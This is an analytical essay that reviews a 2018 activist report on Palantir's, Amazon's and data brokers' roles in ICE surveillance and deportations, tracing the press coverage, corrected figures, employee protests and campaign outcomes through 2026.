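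Custody is harder to replace with data. Georgetown Law noted that, as of 2020, about 70 percent of ICE arrests began with notice that a person was about to leave jail or prison. If a jail refuses to give that notice, ICE may still know that the person is there and where they live, but its officers have to go out and find them. ICE turned to motor vehicle departments and data brokers as sanctuary policies spread, which suggests that the policies were getting in its way. Calling the policies "obsolete" therefore went too far, though "weakened" would have been fair.

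The network of regional police agreements was also growing less than the introduction implies. In May 2017, an ICE spokesperson said the agency had made no new agreements since October 2011. Empower reported this, and its map of the network dates from 2011. However, an old agreement can give ICE access to more records as the partner's database grows. The FBI's national data exchange, which had absorbed one of ICE's original partners, was receiving data from more than 5,300 agencies by August 2015.

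### Criminal investigations or deportation?

Palantir publicly tried to separate its work from the detention and deportation of undocumented immigrants, according to WNYC. The best argument for that position is that HSI, the main user of Palantir's software, investigates serious crime. Its cases include human trafficking, money laundering, weapons smuggling and cybercrime, according to the DHS assessment. ICM's alerts about overlapping cases are useful for such work. Claude Arnold, a former HSI agent in Los Angeles, told WNYC that it was "just amazing" how the software connected people through a phone number or an address.

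But the same privacy assessment shows that the separation was never complete. ERO used ICM to manage the cases it sent for criminal prosecution, and also searched it for information on civil cases. Government lawyers arguing for deportation had access too. DHS had made all this public in June 2016.

The emails that WNYC obtained in 2019 exposed a different weakness in Palantir's position by showing that HSI also made civil arrests. In late 2017, an HSI supervisor in New York told team leaders to use FALCON's mobile app in an upcoming operation to send a command center information about "the subjects encountered in the stores". On 10 January 2018, ICE raided nearly a hundred 7-Eleven stores across the country, at least 16 of them in New York City. The app also let agents search immigration histories, family relationships and border crossings.

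Nationally, civil arrests in workplace operations rose from 172 to 1,525 in a year, and there were more than 700 criminal arrests, mostly of workers and not employers. The emails show that ICE planned to use Palantir's software during a raid, which is hard to reconcile with a clear division between investigating crime and enforcing immigration law. They don't show how many of the arrests depended on the app, and agents could have raided the stores without it.

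### Palantir, the brokers and ICE in 2025 and 2026

DHS no longer describes Palantir's work as only investigative. In a statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), it said the company had spent 14 years providing ICE with "solutions for investigative case management and enforcement operations". Palantir's newer products clearly support enforcement operations.

In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir about $30 million to develop ImmigrationOS, which heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system* described as an extension of ICM for deportation work. It is meant to help ICE choose whom to arrest, follow cases through to removal, and track people who leave on their own. ICE added the money to its existing ICM contract, which had grown to over $145 million by March 2026, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting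 Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026). According to a September 2025 award notice reported by ExecutiveGov, ERO was already using the system.

A second tool, ELITE, helps officers decide where to go. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed in January 2026 that the tool maps potential deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable the address is. Fortune (2026) reported that it draws on Medicaid data. Its user guide also names USCIS and "CLEAR", which Feng and Stanley took to be the Thomson Reuters product. ICE agents testified that the app shows how many people in an area have an "immigration nexus", a category that can include naturalized citizens. DHS has described the tool's AI output as limited and subject to human checks.

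ELITE would be hard to investigate with Empower's methods. Empower's best source on ICM was a privacy assessment, but DHS never published the one the law requires for ELITE, according to Loftus (2026) in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*. Loftus also found that new staff could use ELITE before passing background checks.

LexisNexis is also part of this arrangement. In August 2026, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to pay the broker millions of dollars for continued access to data that ICE could feed into a Palantir platform. The data would be partly for ERO, the division that carries out deportations, whereas the direct link Empower found in 2018 was between a broker and the software HSI used for analysis.

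Palantir's contracts have grown accordingly. The Quaker campaign organization AFSC (2026) counted more than $287 million in ICE awards to the company since 2011, and in February 2026 DHS signed a purchasing agreement with it worth up to $1 billion. In October, ICE canceled a competition for a system to track visa screening and chose Palantir's Foundry platform instead (Tang, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, 2026). A month later, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, agreed with President Trump that the immigration crackdown had gone too far, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026).

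## How did the press, the companies and campaigners respond?

Palantir's work for ICE was already notorious by October 2018, so most reporters treated Amazon's role as the news. MIT Technology Review wrote that Amazon had been as central as Palantir, and Quartz headlined its story *Amazon is “fueling” ICE deportations, a new report says*. In Fortune, Corbett focused more on mass surveillance and its possible effects on protesters as well as immigrants. One interviewee, the chair of Oakland's privacy commission, drew a comparison with the use of IBM's punch cards in the Holocaust. Axios's story was the most restrained. It mostly used Empower's wording and attributed the line about Amazon "serving as DHS's database" to a Mijente blog post.

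Microsoft got more attention than the findings justified. Empower had found little about it beyond a general services contract, but Common Dreams named it in the headline *Amazon, Microsoft, and Palantir Among Tech Giants Making Huge Profits*. The Guardian, Democracy Now! and The Hill (in *Tech firms profit on push to reduce immigration*) listed it with Amazon and Palantir in their opening lines. They probably included Microsoft because its employees had protested against its ICE contract that summer.

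Reporters repeated some of the mistakes in the groups' introduction and added others:

| Outlet | Published version | What the report supports |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | Three companies' committees gave over $250,000 to the two sponsors of the 2014 purchasing law | At least $151,000 to the sponsors, with the rest going to six other members |
| MIT Technology Review | AWS hosts biometric data on 230 million people | AWS holds backups of the data |
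| The Guardian | The biometric application for Mexico has partnerships with AWS and Microsoft Azure | The contractor has those partnerships, and the host is undisclosed |
| Corbett | DHS has the largest technology budget in the federal government | The Defense Department spends more, and the Treasury spends a larger share of its budget |
| The Hill | Microsoft is a "close second" to Amazon in federal authorizations | 204 for Amazon and 150 for Microsoft |
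| Democracy Now! | Data management takes 10 percent of a $44 billion budget | Technology takes 9.4 percent of about $72 billion |

The Guardian also linked the unrest at Microsoft to the Mexican program, but the employees had objected to the company's contract with ICE, as Fortune (2018) reported in June. On Democracy Now!, Jacinta González of Mijente said that Amazon and other companies began lobbying for government cloud services in 2010, but the lobbying that Empower documented was for the 2014 law.

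None of these mistakes affects the finding that ICM was moving to Amazon's servers, but the budget figure has continued to circulate. Tucson Spotlight's *Tech firms’ ICE ties spotlighted by #NoTechForICE campaign* put data management at about 10 percent of a $64 billion DHS budget for fiscal 2026, which appears to apply the 2018 percentage to a new total.

### Replies and objections

An AWS spokesperson had no comment for MIT Technology Review, and neither Amazon nor Palantir answered The Guardian or Axios. Microsoft sent The Guardian its July statement about email and document management. None of these stories included a reply from ICE or DHS. No company disputed any specific finding in this coverage, but that doesn't mean the findings are correct.

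Reporters quoted statements that executives had made before the report. According to The Hill, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that the company's work for ICE did not directly contribute to separating families. Jeff Bezos had discussed a Pentagon contract at a conference the week before, saying that Amazon would keep supporting the Defense Department and that society's "immune response" would prevent harmful uses of its technology.

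Amazon's most detailed defense also predates the report. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, wrote that customers must use technology responsibly or face legal penalties, and that it would be wrong to ban a promising technology because someone might misuse it later. Fortune quoted him in its June story about Amazon's face recognition software. His argument is less persuasive for the hosting of ICM, because Amazon could have read how ICE officers used that system in a public document ICE had written two years earlier.

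Microsoft's statement expressed faith in "our fundamental democratic institutions and values". This suggested a different defense, that voters and Congress should settle immigration policy and a supplier that cuts off an agency substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The groups had partly anticipated this argument in their introduction, where they wrote that significant change in Washington was unlikely under the Trump administration, so they would turn to local allies and the private sector.

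The groups want to abolish ICE, but the report's introduction doesn't say who should take over HSI's investigations of human trafficking and weapons smuggling. HSI uses Palantir's software in those investigations, so a successful boycott would disrupt them along with deportations. InfluenceWatch, which profiles advocacy groups from a conservative standpoint, quotes the abolition passage in its entry on the groups' campaign.

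According to Paromita Shah, a co-author of the 2018 report, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has since argued that the company's products are the best guardians of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Shah, interviewed by Jackson (2026) in *ICE and the Architecture of Authoritarianism*, called this an after-the-fact justification. Karp's argument has some merit if the software records who looked up whom, because a supervisor or a court can then check. But a record of a search doesn't make the search lawful, and someone has to be willing to look at it. Shah also rejected the charge that the campaigners are against technology, saying they care about who controls it and what it is for.

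### The protests inside Amazon

Amazon employees had begun protesting before the report came out. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union released documents about Amazon's marketing of Rekognition, its face recognition software, to police. The next month, during the uproar over family separation, employees circulated a letter asking Jeff Bezos to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement and to remove Palantir from AWS. MediaWell's *Amazon Staff Demand Jeff Bezos Stop Selling Face Scanning Tech to Police* quotes their refusal to "contribute to tools that violate human rights". Nineteen shareholders also wrote to Bezos that week, worried that Amazon might sell Rekognition to authoritarian governments.

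On 16 October, a week before the report came out, an anonymous employee repeated the demands in an essay on the website Medium. By then more than 450 employees had signed a letter to Bezos. Press accounts differ on whether this was a second letter. Business Insider wrote that staff had sent it a few weeks earlier and had received no reply, while KTVB reported that the signatures were on the June letter. Both could be right if the organizers collected names over the summer and delivered the letter again in the fall.

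On the same day as the report, The Daily Beast's *Amazon Pushes ICE to Buy Its Face Recognition Surveillance Tech* reported that Amazon had pitched Rekognition to ICE that summer. Emails obtained by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described a June meeting at a California office of McKinsey, a consulting firm that then had a contract with ICE. In a follow-up email, an AWS salesperson thanked ICE for its interest in using AWS "to support ICE and the HSI mission", according to Prison Divest's *Amazon pitching surveillance technology to ICE* (2018).

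Amazon replied that it had been one of several technology companies at a McKinsey "boot camp" and had followed up with interested customers, as it usually did. ICE said it had no contract for Rekognition, but Axios' *Amazon under scrutiny for marketing to ICE* (2018) reported that the agency wouldn't say how often it had discussed the product with Amazon. The emails show that Amazon pitched Rekognition to ICE, but not that ICE bought it.

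Empower had finished its research two months earlier, so the Rekognition story was a separate discovery. Quartz and Democracy Now! covered it together with the report, which helped both. The employees influenced the report at least as much as it influenced them, since Empower cited their June letter.

### What happened to the demand on cities?

The groups ended their introduction with three demands. They wanted cities and states to stop sharing data with ICE through their contracts, drop data brokers that work with the agency, and cancel any contracts with Palantir. They wanted technology workers to keep speaking out. They also called for more research into Amazon and Palantir, including the companies' campaign donations and how agents use tools like ICM.

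Mijente pursued all three through a campaign called No Tech for ICE. It had already taken a giant cage labeled "ICE" to the Burning Man festival that summer to embarrass the technology executives who go there. In its launch text, Mijente said it was targeting Amazon because the company had the largest role and also depended on consumers, including millions of Latinos. Palantir, by contrast, does not sell to consumers.

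The campaign later paid more attention to data brokers. In April 2022, *How Does ICE Access Our Personal Data to Target Us?* (Batista, 2022) singled out Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. Democracy Now!'s *Private Data Brokers Help ICE Skirt Sanctuary Policies and Target Immigrants* (2022) reported that, the same week, immigrant rights groups released documents showing that ICE had used a LexisNexis contract to get jail booking data from Colorado sheriffs in real time. Colorado's laws were meant to keep local police from helping ICE in this way. Mijente and a Colorado coalition published a report on the arrangement, which relied on an alert system for jail releases.

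Campaigners found a similar gap in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county had limited information sharing with ICE in 2011, but its contract with Appriss, a company that notifies survivors of domestic violence, allowed the company to share data with the agency. In a statement published with Shah's *Witness Testimony* (2026), Mijente's political director, Tania Unzueta, said it took six years to uncover this loophole. Local advocates were only "coming close" to closing it in July 2026. The previous October, the county board had reapproved a contract with a data firm linked to ICE while raids were under way in Chicago, according to a South Side Weekly story cited in EPIC's *Data Broker Harms to Immigrants*.

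Cook County shows how slowly the first demand works even where politicians are sympathetic. A sanctuary law can be in force for years while an ordinary service contract undoes part of it, and somebody has to read the contract to find out. Empower did this kind of work in 2018, and in January 2025 it published a similar study of New Mexico with Mijente and two other groups, according to Somos Un Pueblo Unido (2025), the local group among them.

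Other local efforts have weaker ties to the report. Action Network's *Palantir Out of Colorado* hosts a pledge to refuse the company tax breaks, donations and places at career fairs, and refers signers to No Tech for ICE. Palantir had a new headquarters in Florida by March 2026, but there's no evidence that the pledge was a factor. Two efforts in New Jersey can't be traced to the 2018 report. Documented's *Immigrant Advocates Are Targeting Tech* (2025) reported that Make the Road, an immigrant organization, was campaigning against Palantir because it feared that ImmigrationOS would use data people had given the state against their families. A township has since passed an ordinance that *ICE and Data Centers Aren’t New, But Face Growing Pushback* (McCoy, 2026) called the first in the country to reflect the link between deportation and big technology companies.

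*The Fight Against Big Tech's Impact on Deportations* (Batista, 2025), Mijente's own history of the campaign, lists reports, protests and alliances but no city that canceled a Palantir contract, though it would have been the natural place to mention one. Batista also credits the 2018 report with showing that ICE used Palantir's technology to arrest relatives of migrant children who had arrived alone. Neither the groups' introduction nor Empower's executive summary contains that finding.

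### Did technology workers keep speaking out?

Tech workers did protest, but the companies kept the business. González said in 2018 that there were rumors of organizing even inside Palantir. In May 2025 former employees publicly condemned the company's work with the Trump administration (Michigan Public, *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration*, 2025). Their protest came seven years after the report and a few weeks after ICE ordered ImmigrationOS, so the new contract is a likelier cause. Former employees also have less power over a company than the current employees whom the groups had addressed.

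The employees' request about Palantir failed, since ICM was still running on AWS in 2023. NYU Stern's *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025) described Palantir's work with ICE as having deepened. Protest had seemed more promising in 2018, when Google gave up a Pentagon contract after its employees objected. Google had many other customers, but government work is central to Palantir's business, and Palantir's executives have openly defended that work.

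The No Tech for ICE campaign has since widened its demands and now calls on every technology company that works with the agency to stop immediately. It also organizes students to cut off the companies' supply of recruits. In 2025 Mijente joined dozens of groups in a newer national campaign, Purge Palantir. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organization, was still updating its page for that campaign, *Purge Palantir* (2025), in August 2026.

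### Who used the research?

The third demand has had the clearest results. Georgetown Law's *American Dragnet* took company names from the report. Erik Jacobson of Montclair State University summarized the report for an online library of immigration research, emphasizing the role employees could play and the map of connections between companies and agencies. The civil liberties site Privacy SOS valued the report for breaking the secrecy around government contracts. In 2022 The Verge credited groups like Mijente with the growing scrutiny of ICE's private contractors, though that was praise for the whole campaign, not the report specifically.

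Mijente published the most obvious sequel, *The Tech Behind ICE*, on 23 June 2026 with Just Futures Law, which Shah runs, and the Surveillance Resistance Lab. The researchers added up ICE and CBP contracts with 11 companies that they consider suppliers of surveillance technology. The Guardian's *Report sheds light on ICE’s booming arsenal of hi-tech surveillance tools* gave the totals as under $50 million in 2013, just over $310 million in 2025 and $513 million in 2026. According to Guerrero, the last figure covers only the first four months of the year. Palantir and Anduril, a maker of drones and border towers, account for most of the recent growth.

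The new report also returns to the revolving door between government and contractors. Mizue Aizeki, who co-wrote it, told Jackson that a former Anduril employee had become chief information officer of DHS while keeping half a million dollars of the company's stock. This is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than anything Empower found in 2018, because the official has a financial stake in a contractor while in office.

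Journalists have also examined ICE contractors' political donations. In These Times' *ICE-Cold Cash* counted more than $1.7 million in donations from ICE contractors to members of Congress. Mollenkamp (2026), in *ICE’s Favorite Companies Pumped More Than $12 Million In Political Dollars*, reported a much larger sum for the 2026 midterms. The groups had asked for analyses like these, but nothing shows that their request prompted them. The totals can't be compared with Empower's $250,000, since Empower counted only three companies' committees and In These Times included private prison firms.

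The report came up in July 2026 at a shadow hearing, which members of Congress hold outside the committee system and without the power to compel witnesses. Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, opened the hearing, which had the same title as *The Tech Behind ICE*. Unzueta called the 2018 report "seminal" and asked Congress to investigate the contractors and defund the agencies. Unzueta also said that Palantir had "received" more than $1.8 billion in federal contracts since 2025, but that sum counts the full $1 billion ceiling of the DHS purchasing agreement as money paid.
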